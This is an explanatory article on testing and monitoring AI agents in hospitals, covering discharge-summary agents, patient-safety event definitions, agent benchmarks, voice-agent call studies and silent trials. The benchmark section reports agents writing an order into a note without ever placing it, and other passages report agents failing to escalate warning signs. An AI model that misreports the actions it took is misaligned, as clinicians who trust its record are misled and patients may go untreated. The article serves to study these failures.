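# AI Agents in Hospitals: Safety Testing Before Go-Live and Monitoring for Patient Harm Afterwards

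## AI agents in hospitals and the meaning of a patient safety event

An AI agent in a hospital is software that carries out several steps of clinical or administrative work towards a goal, such as preparing a discharge or answering a patient's call. It is usually built around a large language model (LLM), an AI model that reads and writes text. Tools let the model search the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's digital patient record, and sometimes use a messaging system or an appointment book. Some hospitals had agents in routine use by 2025. They then had to work out how to test an agent before it affects real care, and how to find out afterwards whether it has harmed anyone. The answers depend a good deal on what a hospital means by "agent" and "harm".

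### How an agent differs from a risk score or a chatbot

Hospitals used predictive software long before they used agents. Risk-scoring software takes data from a patient's record and returns a number, such as the chance of readmission, and a clinician decides what to do with it. A language model can also work this way. The review *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) includes the example of NYUTron, which developers trained on a health system's clinical notes and tuned to make clinical and operational predictions. A simple chatbot returns text instead of a number, but it still answers one question at a time.

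Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare*, left both kinds out of the 223 studies they reviewed. They counted a system as an agent if it had at least one of four properties:

- it runs in several steps or loops, and the output of one step influences the next;
- it calls on outside tools or databases as it goes;
- it keeps a memory of the task between steps;
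- it divides the work among several roles or modules.

The test applies to the whole system, not the model inside it, so the same LLM can be a chatbot in one product and the core of an agent in another.

Requiring only one property out of four is a low standard. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* (2026) describes a more independent system, an LLM that takes actions itself and hands work back to a person only when the task needs judgment or authorization. Stanford's discharge-summary agent, MedAgentBrief, easily meets the one-property standard but is less independent than the system the paper describes.

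### A discharge summary, step by step

A discharge summary tells a patient's outpatient doctors what happened during a hospital stay. A Stanford physician estimated that each one takes her 15 to 30 minutes to write, according to Stanford Report's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026). Stanford researchers built MedAgentBrief to draft these summaries and deployed it on a 24-bed unit on August 1, 2025.

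*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025) describes how the software works. It first collects the physicians' notes from the stay. The LLM writes an initial draft from only the admission note and the latest progress note. It then goes through the remaining progress notes in date order, adds the medically important facts from each to the draft, and tags every new statement with the note it came from. Next, the LLM checks the draft for claims that the notes do not support and corrects them. Finally, the software turns the tags into citations. In the pilot, this process ran overnight, and each morning the physicians received an email with drafts for their patients, which they could edit, use or ignore.

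Stanford reported no case of the first step opening the wrong patient's record, but if that happened, every later step would work correctly on the wrong notes. The initial draft would describe another patient's admission, and the refinement would add that patient's medication changes. The verification pass would probably miss the error, because it compares the draft with the same notes that produced it. The citations would lead to real notes from the wrong patient's record.

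A partial mix-up could be harder to spot. In the 30 hospital stays that Grolleau and colleagues used for testing, the median patient had 12 progress notes. One misfiled note among 12 could put another patient's diagnosis into an otherwise accurate summary. An agent with permission to act might then book a follow-up for that diagnosis or message the patient about it.

MedAgentBrief's remaining safeguard is a clinician's review before the output takes effect. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (2025) provides some evidence on how well such review works. Six physicians wrote discharge notes with the help of LLM drafts, and an audit of 50 drafts found one that recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the physicians deleted the passage, but the least experienced left it in. This shows that a physician asked to review a draft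 can miss a fabrication, though one error and six readers are too few to estimate how often.

### Drafting, acting after approval, acting alone

The harm an error can cause depends on how much the agent is allowed to do before a person checks its work. A drafting agent produces text, and a clinician decides whether any of it enters the record. An agent that acts after approval prepares an action, such as placing an order or sending a referral or message, and carries it out once a clinician confirms. An agent that acts alone completes the task with no human check beforehand.

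Real products can mix these arrangements. *AI Safety in Health Systems*, a white paper from the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), notes that an agent may call in a human only when a case crosses a risk threshold. The agent acts alone below that threshold, so whoever sets it decides how much work goes unreviewed. For cases that do reach a person, the white paper cautions that people tend to over-rely on automated output, which researchers call automation bias.

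Most of the hospital agents that news reports described in 2026 were drafting agents. HLTH's *Epic, Advocate Health and ECU Health Demonstrate Early AI Agent Deployments* (2026) covers several, all built with software from Epic, a large American supplier of record systems. ECU Health in North Carolina has one agent that summarises records for nurses who handle patient transfers, and another that prepares case managers for discharge-planning rounds. At Advocate Health, an agent condenses a patient's history, medications and notes for the pharmacist who verifies medication orders. HLTH calls these agents autonomous, though a pharmacist still verifies the order. Hughes (2026) reported in *Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool* that Ochsner Health in Louisiana was the first to go live with an Epic tool that draws insights from the record for office visits. Stanford switched off MedAgentBrief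 in April 2026, ahead of a similar tool from its record supplier.

Oracle's agent for hospital nurses handles bedside charting as well as summaries, according to Pennic (2026) in *Oracle Health Clinical AI Agent for Nurses Expands Inpatient EHR Automation*. With such a tool, patient safety depends a good deal on whether a nurse confirms each entry before it enters the record.

Agents that act with little or no prior review are found mainly in administrative work. Advocate Health uses agents for parts of infusion scheduling and for messages that prepare patients for treatment. In July, MUSC Health extended "Emily", a voice agent connected to its Epic records, to its retail and specialty pharmacies (Pennic, 2026, *MUSC Health Expands Epic-Integrated AI Agent “Emily” to Retail and Specialty Pharmacy*). Nobody can approve each sentence of a live phone call before the caller hears it, so a voice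 agent acts without prior review at least until the call ends. Errors in administrative work can still harm patients, since a lost refill request may lead to a missed dose.

The range of actions that agents can take is growing. In October 2026 Epic launched a feature that lets its own agents, and those that hospitals build with its tools, perform tasks in other companies' applications (Landi, 2026, *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*). Deans (2026), in *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027*, reported that incoming and outgoing agent connections are due in 2027, and that developers and policy specialists were still discussing which tasks outside software will be able to perform. Epic was also exploring agents for routine visits (Diaz, 2026, *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits*). The more independent kind of clinical agent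 was still largely a prospect at Epic in late 2026.

### Events, near misses and harm

Joyce and colleagues give the common definition of a patient safety event as a process, action or omission that harms a patient or could do so. They define harm as unintended physical or emotional injury that medical care caused or contributed to, and that leads to extra monitoring, treatment, a hospital stay or death. An adverse event is a patient safety event in which care harmed the patient.

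Some definitions are narrower. The Harvard Medical Practice Study, as quoted in PSNet's *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors* (2019), counted only injuries that were caused by medical management rather than the underlying disease, and that prolonged the stay or left the patient with a disability at discharge. If an agent's mistaken message about a test result caused a panic attack that needed treatment, Joyce and colleagues' definition would cover it, but the Harvard definition probably would not unless the attack lengthened a hospital stay.

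US patient safety agencies define "near miss" differently. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, or AHRQ (2024), sorts safety reports into incidents, which reached the patient whether or not they did harm; near misses, which did not reach the patient; and unsafe conditions, which make an event more likely. The glossary of the Betsy Lehman Center, a patient safety agency in Massachusetts, uses "near miss" for any event in which only chance prevented harm to the patient. One of its examples is a patient with a penicillin allergy who receives penicillin and happens not to react, which AHRQ would class as an incident. The broader definition suits AI agents better, because a wrong message that reaches a patient but by luck does no harm is as useful a warning as one that a nurse intercepts.

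Some bodies have widened the idea of an event further for AI. In 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) published voluntary guidance, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*. It lists unsafe recommendations, major degradation after an update and biased outputs as ways in which AI may contribute to a near miss or harm. The two organizations ask hospitals to treat these "like patient safety events" and log them in their incident systems. Joyce and colleagues describe the guidance slightly differently, reporting that it extends patient safety events to systemic errors involving unsafe recommendations, performance failures or degradation, and near misses.

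Under either interpretation, a hospital may have something to record before it can identify an affected patient. If a summarising agent starts omitting allergies after a model update, the fault belongs in the log. Determining whether the software contributed to a particular injury is a separate and harder task.

Many organisations grade severity with AHRQ's harm scale, which runs from no harm through mild, moderate and severe harm to death. The Oregon Patient Safety Commission's reporting form defines severe harm as bodily injury that significantly interferes with a patient's functioning or quality of life. Moderate harm interferes with either to a lesser degree. Mild harm means minimal symptoms or loss of function, or an injury whose only consequences are extra treatment, monitoring or a longer stay.

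The form records the harm that remains after staff have discovered the problem and tried to limit it, so a dangerous error can score low if staff limit the harm well. To account for this, Duke Health gives "mitigated harm" its own category on its safety dashboards, between harm and near miss.

### One set of drafts, several counts

The number of patient safety events in the Stanford pilot depends heavily on the definition. Physicians gave feedback on 100 of MedAgentBrief's drafts and used the AHRQ scale to rate the harm each could have caused the patient if nobody had edited it. They found no potential for harm in 88 drafts, potential for mild harm in 11 and for moderate harm in one.

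| What the hospital counts as an event | Events in 100 drafts |
|---|---|
| Any potential for harm | 12 |
| Potential for moderate harm or worse | 1 |
| Potential for severe harm or worse | 0 |

The drafts are the same in every row. A hospital using the first rule would log 12 events, most of them minor, and the physicians thought nine of the 11 mild harms were unlikely to happen. A hospital using the last rule could truthfully report none. A rule that counts only actual injuries would also miss every fault that a physician corrected before signing, however serious.

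The only draft rated moderate recorded a switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics. It left out that the patient had already finished a nine-day course and was taking the oral drug to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. Two independent investigators later decided that the summary posed no risk, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*, so the count in the middle row also drops to zero.

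Safety figures also depend on which errors are counted. ECU Health said that its transfer agent had produced no hallucinations, meaning invented content, since deployment. But an agent that doesn't hallucinate can still leave out a great deal. In the Stanford feedback, hallucinations were the rarest fault, appearing in 2% of drafts, while 20% had inaccuracies and 25% had omissions. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a 2026 systematic review, found that published studies reported safety using incompatible denominators, which makes their results hard to compare.

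To interpret any such count, a reader needs to know when counting began, how many chances there were for something to go wrong, and how many events went unrecorded. Counting normally begins at go-live, when a tool's output or actions start to affect real care. Each occasion on which the agent could have caused an event is an exposure. A report needs to state the unit it uses to count exposures, because totals can differ widely between units. The Stanford pilot, for example, covered 384 discharges but produced 1,274 drafts.

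The capture rate is the share of real events that a detection method records. It is usually unknown for voluntary reporting and probably differs by type of event. In AHRQ's *Network of Patient Safety Databases Chartbook, 2019* (2019), 75.5% of about 1.1 million reports concerned incidents and 19.0% concerned near misses, although AHRQ thought near misses might well be more common in practice.

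## Tests on simulated patients and past records

Developers and hospitals can test an agent before go-live on simulated patients or on the records of patients whose treatment is over. The agent's errors can't hurt anyone in these tests, and the tester usually knows the right answer in advance. Most published evidence on medical agents comes from such tests. *Agentic AI in medicine*, which mapped 557 studies, found that they relied mainly on public benchmarks, simulated settings, retrospective data and small expert panels, and that researchers measured the reliability of an agent's process less consistently than the accuracy of its results.

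### Grading the trace

An agent can give a correct answer using a method that would harm another patient. For example, it might recommend the right dose of an antibiotic without checking the patient's kidney function. A test that grades only the answer would pass the agent, but skipping that check could cause an overdose in someone whose kidneys are failing. To catch the omission, a tester has to grade the trace, which is the recorded sequence of what the agent read, which tools it called and what it did.

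| What the tester checks | A failure that a good final answer can hide |
|---|---|
| Patient identity | The agent opened the chart of another patient with the same name |
| Facts retrieved | It never looked up kidney function, and the dose happened to be right |
| Tool calls | The note mentions a referral, but the record contains none |
| Limits obeyed | It read or changed data outside its permissions |
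| Escalation to a human | It answered a patient with warning signs and alerted nobody |
| Recovery from error | An allergy search failed, and it carried on as if the patient had no allergies |

Tang and Wang (2026), in *MedHarnessBench*, turned checks like these into seven separate scores and reported them next to the ordinary pass rate. Their score for patient evidence has two parts:

score = w₁ × (required facts found ÷ facts required) + w₂ × (1 for the right patient, 0 for the wrong one)

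The two weights add up to 1. With equal weights, an agent that found all the required facts but attached them to the wrong patient would score 0.5, which seems generous for such a serious error. A separate conduct score falls to zero after any critical violation, and a hospital would do better to treat wrong-patient errors the same way. Tang and Wang also leave a check out of the score when nothing in a run calls for it, so an agent whose searches all succeeded gets no credit for recovering from errors.

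Separate scores can also reveal trade-offs. *PatientFlowSynth* (2026) contains 18,000 tasks, grouped so that the question stays the same while the evidence in the chart changes. It separately scores the agent's answer, the records the agent cites and the searches the task requires. When the researchers added guidance on the status of a patient's visits, more runs met the strictest standard, but the agents agreed less often with the reference answer "insufficient evidence". A single combined score could have shown only an improvement.

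### A message after surgery

*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) gives a constructed example of a run that goes wrong even though every part of the software works. A patient recovering from an operation reports a new symptom in a message, and an agent handles it.

| Step | What the agent does | What a check on the trace finds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens a session for the message | Nothing wrong |
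| 2 | Retrieves the chart and a kidney test that is 105 minutes old | The limit for medication decisions is 60 minutes: block |
| 3 | Classifies the symptom as routine discomfort | The same message in other words gets a different classification: flag |
| 4 | Drafts advice to adjust a medication and alerts no clinician | The symptom called for a clinician: escalate |
| 5 | Logs the episode as resolved, with no link to the chart data behind the advice | A reviewer could not reconstruct the decision: flag |
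| 6 | Puts a follow-up task in the nurses' queue at low priority, where it misses the shift handover | The handoff came too late: escalate |

The steps after the block show what would have happened if nobody had enforced it. Tests of the separate components would have found no fault, because the record search returned well-formed data, the classifier met its accuracy target on its own test set, and the message read well.

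The check for stale results stops this episode before the agent gives any advice, but that is partly luck. Mirto and colleagues note that the agent would fail to escalate even with a fresh kidney test. If the test had been 30 minutes old, no check could have stopped the message before the escalation rule at step 4, so a hospital that tested only for stale data would have let it through.

The 60-minute limit is also only an illustration. Many inpatients have blood drawn once a day, so a real one-hour limit would block most medication advice, and staff would probably look for ways around it. The example doesn't show how often agents fail like this. Its escalation failure comes from research by Draelos and colleagues on chatbot answers to patients' questions, which gives examples of the problem but does not report a separate rate for it.

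Because of step 3, testers need to repeat each task and vary its wording. An LLM may respond differently when a patient rewords a message, or on a second attempt at the same task, so one successful run is weak evidence.

### Agents inside a simulated health record

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) adapts 100 tasks from real cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. It runs each task three times on a test server that holds de-identified Stanford records and accepts the same standard requests as commercial EHRs. A task takes 27 tool calls on average.

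In one sample task from Liu and colleagues, a patient with adrenal insufficiency writes that their fatigue is worse and asks whether their hydrocortisone dose is adequate. The agent has to find the current dose and recent tests, judge whether the dose is too low, propose a new one, refer the patient to cardiology, plan what to do if symptoms persist, and document these steps. A program then checks that the referral exists in the record, and an LLM grades the reasoning against a rubric. In a published replay of this task, Claude Opus 4.6 passed two of the six checkpoints.

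An agent completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint. The leaderboard's top scores in mid-2026 were:

| Model | Completed on a single attempt | Completed on all three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.3% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.7% | 13% |

Under the all-or-nothing rule, these scores are lower than the pass rates for individual checkpoints. Each task has about seven checkpoints, so an agent that passed each one 90% of the time would complete only about 48% of tasks, if failures were independent. The rule is still fair for an agent that works alone, because a patient needs both the dose change and the referral.

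The types of failure are more useful to a hospital than the ranking. Liu and colleagues compared GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 4.6 and found that both rarely reached a wrong clinical conclusion. More often they left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. When an action failed, the agent had usually written the correct order in its note but never placed it. That error is dangerous because a clinician who reads the note would assume the order exists.

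Newer models would probably score higher. On MedAgentBench, an earlier Stanford test with 300 shorter tasks, the best model at first scored 70%, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents*. In a follow-up described in *Medmarks* (2026), GPT-4.1 scored 91%, and 98% once the researchers added a memory component. In *HealthAgentBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra passed all 11 tasks on building prediction models from patient data. Agents still struggled with exhaustive searches, such as finding the errors in eight tables of records with more than 800,000 rows in total.

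PhysicianBench scores measure little about wrong-patient errors, because the instructions give the agent the patient's identifier and each test server holds only that patient's record. MedAgentBench puts 100 patients in one environment, which makes a mix-up possible. To measure the risk, a hospital would have to make mix-ups likely on purpose, for instance by including two patients who share a name and birth date, or by filing one patient's note in another's chart. The tester would then compare the identifier on every record the agent opened with the intended patient's. Without that comparison, an error such as drafting a discharge summary from the wrong patient's notes would go unnoticed.

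### Stroke treatment from past cases

*A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test, using past records, of software for acute ischaemic stroke, in which a blocked artery deprives part of the brain of blood. Doctors must quickly choose between a clot-dissolving drug, mechanical removal of the clot and standard medical care, and the drug can cause fatal bleeding if given to an unsuitable patient.

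The software divides the work among three LLM agents. One summarizes the case, another reasons through four steps that specialists drew from clinical guidelines, and the last must choose one of the three treatments or conclude that the patient has some other condition. Yan and colleagues compared this arrangement with the same models working alone and answering in free text. They used 1,937 patients from two Chinese hospitals and 144 published case reports, most of them difficult. They counted the treatment chosen by the patient's doctors as the correct answer only if two senior stroke clinicians agreed that it followed the guidelines.

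The arrangement helped every model. DeepSeek-R1, the most accurate, rose from 68.5% to 83.0% correct treatment recommendations. The safety results, averaged over six models, also improved:

| Share of cases with at least one | Single model | Three agents | Three agents with DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 33.6% | 20.6% | 10.9% |
| Omission | 38.5% | 24.5% | 14.7% |

At the average three-agent rates, about 21 of every 100 patients would get a recommendation with something invented, and about 25 would get one with something left out. Some recommendations could have both faults, so between 25 and 45 patients would get a faulty one. With DeepSeek-R1, the range is 15 to 26. A doctor couldn't tell in advance which recommendations were faulty, and would have to check every one against the chart in the limited time available for treatment.

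The rates don't measure how dangerous the faults are, because an invented detail of family history and a missing blood thinner each count as one faulty case, even though only the second is likely to kill someone. Some of the faults were serious. In one example from the study, the software found the relevant facts, added an invented one and recommended the wrong treatment.

Yan and colleagues thought the best model's error rates might be acceptable for decision support if a physician makes the final decision. They tested this in a randomized comparison in which 12 physicians reviewed 161 new patients with or without DeepSeek-R1's advice. The physicians' treatment decisions matched those of the hospital's specialist team 88.6% of the time with the advice and 73.1% without it, so they still got about one decision in nine wrong with the advice. The published odds ratio of 2.86 has a 95% confidence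 interval of 2.27 to 3.60, which is far too narrow for 161 single decisions. Either the physicians judged many cases more than once or the analysis overstates its precision.

The task was probably easier than real emergency work. The researchers excluded cases with incomplete information and gave the software each case as one prepared paragraph, so it never had to find the right chart or detect a missing result. However, all of the models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well make fewer errors.

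### Hippocratic AI's 307,000 test calls

Hippocratic AI, an American company that sells a voice agent called Polaris, tested it by having clinicians play patients on the phone, which simulates a real call better than a written description does. Polaris handles patient education, follow-up and administrative calls and does not diagnose. The company ran the study itself and said it had hired the clinicians.

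Bhimani (2025), the company's chief medical officer, reported 307,038 calls with 5,969 nurses and 265 physicians. Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues (2026), in the company's later paper, *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale*, reported 306,965 calls, 6,294 nurses and 233 physicians. In the review they describe, the clinician on the call first flagged anything that seemed unsafe. Nurses on the company's staff then decided whether the concern was valid and how much harm the advice could have done. Independent physicians made the final judgment in complex cases.

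Reviewers never saw an error that the caller missed, so this process depends heavily on the first stage. A nurse asked to look for mistakes probably catches more than a patient would, but the share caught is unknown. The true error rates could be higher than the published ones but not lower, unless reviewers upheld unfounded concerns.

The company published results for successive versions, first in *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)* (2025) and then in the 2026 paper. The two accounts disagree about the first version:

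| Version | Correct advice, 2025 | Correct advice, 2026 | Severe-harm errors, 2025 | Severe-harm errors, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris 1.0 | 96.79% | 93.23% | 0.06% | 0.32% |
| Polaris 2.0 | 98.75% | 98.75% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Polaris 3.0 | 99.38% | 99.38% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The 2025 figures show severe-harm errors becoming more common in version 2.0 before disappearing, while the 2026 figures show them falling with every version. The 2026 paper also reports errors that risked death, at 0.06% for version 1.0, so that number may have been listed under the wrong category in the earlier account. That would not explain why the two accounts also differ on how often the advice was correct. Version 3.0 did better than version 2.0 in both accounts, and that comparison deserves the most trust.

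The zero for version 3.0 also does not rule out a small risk of severe harm. Rounding to two decimals hides any rate below 0.005%, or five calls in 100,000, and even if the true count was zero, a rare error could still occur. Mukherjee and colleagues also report that human clinicians on equivalent tasks gave correct advice only 81.16% of the time, but none of their errors risked severe harm either.

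### The same agent on live calls

Mukherjee and colleagues write that Polaris has handled more than 10 million real patient calls. For version 4.0, they report no clinical error in 99.9% of connected calls and class all the errors in the rest as harmless. If that rate held across 10 million calls, about 10,000 would contain a clinical error.

The paper lists this result beside those of the earlier versions, whose figures match those from the simulated test. The 99.38% figure therefore seems to come from test calls and the 99.90% figure from live ones. Clinicians looking for faults probably gave the agent harder calls than ordinary patients do and noticed more of its mistakes, which may explain some of the improvement.

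Most of the live errors concerned escalation, the decision to involve a human:

| Share of connected calls | Polaris 3.0 | Polaris 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Calls escalated to a human | 3.40% | 0.77% |
| Escalation errors | 0.32% | 0.07% |
| Medication errors | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| Errors on laboratory results and vital signs | 0.06% | 0.005% |

Fewer escalations save staff time, but they are safe only if the calls that no longer reach a human didn't need one. Escalation errors fell in about the same proportion as escalations, and both versions made roughly one error for every 11 calls they escalated. The change is harmless if most of the errors were needless transfers, but that ratio is troubling if they were missed emergencies. A hospital that buys a voice agent should ask for separate counts of each kind of error.

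The error rates also depend on how the company finds errors in live calls. LLM-based raters trained on clinicians' judgments score every call, and people review transcripts, escalation logs and incident reports. A transcript can show that the agent gave wrong advice, but not whether the patient followed it.

Some of the live evidence is stronger because it comes from a random sample. Human reviewers rechecked every form field that the agent had filled in on 2.5% of calls. They corrected at least one field in 0.58% of these calls in one period of late 2025 and in 0.44% in another. Speech recognition or software setup caused the error in 60% of the calls that had one, and the form-filling model caused it in the rest. Speech is a particular weakness of voice agents. The system still had a 7.3% error rate on medical speech, and a misheard drug name can lead to a wrong result even if the agent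 handles every later step correctly.

### What simulation can and cannot find

Simulation is very good at finding frequent failures. A fault that affects one case in five has about a 99% chance of appearing at least once in the first 20 cases, so a hospital can find it in an afternoon. But any test the hospital can afford could easily miss a fault that affects one call in 100,000.

Testing without live patients also allows fair comparisons between versions of an agent, because each version can face the same cases under the same conditions. Tang and Wang kept the model, task and tools fixed and changed only the surrounding healthcare software, which supplies evidence, tracks progress and checks actions. With the new software, the agents completed more intermediate steps in 22 of 24 combinations of model and test environment. In a before-and-after comparison on live patients, the software's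 effect would be harder to isolate because the patients would change too.

Testers can also simulate emergencies that hospitals rarely see and could not ethically wait for. For *Intelligent virtual agents in psychotherapy* (2026), two therapists acted out 12 scenarios involving suicidality or substance use with an avatar that ran on GPT-4o. Other therapists found problematic responses in 29% of the conversations and rated 12.5% highly critical. With two testers and 12 scenarios, that is probably seven and three of 24 conversations. The sample is small and the model is old, but three highly critical responses are enough reason to keep such a system away from patients in crisis.

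The results of these tests depend on how closely the simulated patient resembles a real one. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* (2026) used software that plays a patient drawn from real records and reveals facts only when the agent asks for them. This tests whether the agent asks the right questions, which giving it a complete case summary would not. The researchers still had to delete passages of conversation that revealed the right level of care.

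Real callers are less orderly than simulated patients. During a heatwave campaign, Polaris opened a call in English and the patient replied in Spanish that they spoke no English. Polaris switched to Spanish and finished the call, but a hospital that had tested its own agent only in English would not have known whether it could do the same. Nurses who play patients also know which symptoms matter and may mention them sooner than a frightened or confused person would.

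Local records cause a similar problem because a hospital's EHR may contain duplicate charts, scanned letters and abbreviations that only one department uses, while a test server holds tidy data in a standard format. Running the agent in silent mode on the hospital's live data would test it on those records, but not with the staff who will use it. The physicians in Yan and colleagues' study reviewed prepared cases away from the pressure of an emergency room, so their results can't be used to predict how carefully a tired doctor with several patients waiting would check the same advice.

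## Silent trials and the decision to go live

In silent mode, an agent works on a hospital's live data, but the staff who treat the patients never see its output, so its mistakes can't affect patient care. A silent trial is a planned test in silent mode that a hospital can use to decide whether to go live.

### How a silent trial works

The hospital first writes down the results that would justify going live, because it is tempting to lower the bar once the scores are in. The trial then has four steps:

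1. New records reach the agent as they would after launch, for example every morning.
2. The agent does its work, and the software stores the output and the trace where the treating staff can't see them. If the agent tries to place an order or send a message, the software records the attempt and blocks it.
3. Clinicians read a sample of the same records and write down the right answers, preferably without seeing the agent's.
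4. An analyst compares the two sets of answers and checks the result against the thresholds.

The sample that clinicians review has to include cases in which the agent found nothing, or they won't learn what it missed. The patients are still in care, so the hospital also needs a rule for what reviewers should do if they notice a danger the treating team has overlooked.

*The silent trial* (2022) shows why this test matters with an older kind of software, a model that predicted which infants with a swollen kidney had an obstruction. The researchers measured it by AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen infant with an obstruction than to one without. The AUC was 0.90 at first but only 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than a coin toss, so a hospital that had gone live on the first figure would have given doctors worthless predictions. The researchers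 found that the infants' ages, the side of the obstructed kidney and the image format differed from the earlier data. After they corrected for these problems, the AUC recovered to between 0.85 and 0.91 in two independent sets of silent-trial data.

### irAE-Agent at Mass General Brigham

Immune checkpoint inhibitors are cancer drugs that free the immune system to attack tumours. In up to 40% of patients, it also attacks healthy organs, causing immune-related adverse events (irAEs). These include rashes and inflammation of the heart muscle, which can be fatal. Doctors describe most irAEs only in free-text notes. Even among irAEs that lead to a hospital stay, diagnosis codes capture only about 68%.

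Mass General Brigham, a health system in Boston, built irAE-Agent to find these side effects in its notes. *Beyond the Algorithm* (Gallifant, Kellogg and colleagues, 2025) describes its daily run. At 5 a.m. a program collects new notes on patients who received one of the drugs in the past year. A second program sends the notes to an OpenAI model, and the results go into a report for the research team. The run takes less than 30 minutes.

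*An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that checks each note for six of these events and records whether each is current or past. It grades the severity, then records whether the clinician attributed the event to the drug and how certain the diagnosis was. The software runs the detection and grading steps three times, and a further LLM call settles any disagreement between the runs. The agent also quotes the passages behind its answers so that a person can check them without rereading the whole note.

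The agent's first job was to find patients for a research biobank, which has to register them within 96 hours. This was a fairly safe first use because, if the agent misses someone, the biobank loses a participant but the patient's treatment doesn't change.

The researchers tested the agent in stages. Staff spent about six months labelling older notes to create a reference set. The researchers used 26 of these notes to develop the prompts and 263 to test them. Two research coordinators then tried the agent for three months while reviewing charts for a separate study. The silent trial ran from May to July 2025 and covered 884 notes. The researchers also ran a randomized study of how the agent affected research staff's work.

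### What the silent trial found

The researchers scored the agent with F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of reported events that are real, and recall is the share of real events that the agent reports:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

On the older notes, the agent's F1 score for detecting current immune-related adverse events (irAEs) was 0.92. In silent mode, it was 0.72 for current irAEs and 0.79 for past ones. The silent-mode scores also cover whether the clinician attributed the event to the drug and how certain the diagnosis was, but the agent had scored at least 0.92 on those questions on the older notes, so including them does not explain the drop.

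Gallifant and colleagues attribute the lower scores in silent mode mostly to changes in the notes. The reference set came from patients treated between 2015 and 2024, and the live notes used different templates and described a wider range of cases. The prompts may also have fitted the old notes too closely, since the researchers had developed them only on notes from patients with pneumonitis, an inflammation of the lungs. Pneumonitis tied for the best detection score on the older notes, at 0.96, but had the lowest of the six conditions in silent mode, at 0.71.

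Some of the apparent errors may be the reviewers' mistakes. An oncologist and a research assistant both labelled the first 102 notes and agreed closely. The research assistant labelled the other 782 alone, so the reference labels for most of the trial came from one non-physician.

The earlier account gives a much more favourable picture. Gallifant and colleagues had set four thresholds in advance, and in 2025 they reported that the agent had comfortably passed them all over 12 weeks:

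| Measure | Threshold | Result reported in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for detecting any irAE | at least 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Precision | at least 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Median time to alert | under 2 days | 24 hours |
| Labels that the human reviewer changed | under 10% | 2% |

Partly because of this margin, the team was considering the agent for clinical work, including triage for the service that treats irAEs. The overall F1 of 0.76 in the 2026 paper barely passes, and the F1 for current irAEs, the ones that matter for triage, falls short at 0.72.

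The two publications probably measured different things. Detecting that a note mentions any irAE is easier than labelling each condition correctly. The result also depends heavily on whether errors are counted per label or per note. The agent produced 36 labels for each of 884 notes, or 31,824 in total. It differed from the reviewer on severity grade in 335 notes, on the drug's role in 113 and on certainty in 152. If each of these mismatches involved a single label, the reviewer disagreed with 600 labels, or 1.9%. So the agent could have had 98% of its labels right and still have made a grading error in 38% of notes. It would pass if a hospital set its threshold per label, but might fail if the threshold were set per note.

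Even the 0.76 may overstate the agent's performance. For the older notes, the researchers averaged the F1 for events that were present with the F1 for events that were absent. Most labels in a note are "absent", and these are easy to get right. If the silent-mode figure is the same kind of average and the "absent" labels scored about 0.99, the score for events that were present would be only about 0.53. A hospital planning to use such an agent for triage should ask for its recall on current, severe events to find out how many sick patients it would miss.

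### Where the work went

Gallifant and colleagues also interviewed 20 clinicians, engineers and informatics leaders who had worked on the agent or on the hospital's wider strategy. They concluded that more than 80% of the effort went into implementation rather than writing prompts and developing the model. They divide the implementation work into connecting the data, validation, showing economic value, managing drift, and governance.

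The 80% figure seems to be the team's own estimate for one project, so it isn't a reliable basis for other hospitals' budgets. It also includes validation, which many people would count as model development. But the details make the general finding believable. The team first planned to analyse notes in real time, then realised that a daily run would meet the biobank's deadline and avoid a costly custom data feed. The hospital's central store stripped the formatting from notes to save space, which affected how they looked to reviewers. Changes in suppliers' tools forced the engineers to rebuild parts of the system every few months.

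Difficulties with implementation can also end a project before launch. FMOL Health in Louisiana cancelled its contract for a billing tool before go-live because the work was "far more complex than what we were told", its chief information officer said in Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI tools that health systems retired in '25*.

### What silent mode cannot reveal

Silent mode can't show how staff will behave once they rely on the agent's output, because they don't see it during the trial. A doctor may check the first 50 drafts carefully and skim the next 500. Nurses may stop looking for problems they expect the agent to find. Doctors may copy the agent's wording into their notes, which the agent reads the next day.

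In the randomized study of irAE-Agent, each of 17 research staff labelled one set of notes with the agent's suggestions and another without them. With the suggestions, the median time per note fell from about seven minutes to four, and the share of notes in which all six current severity grades were right rose from 19.4% to 25.9%. Agreement between staff, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose much more, from 0.22 to 0.85 in one set of notes and from 0.51 to 0.82 in the other.

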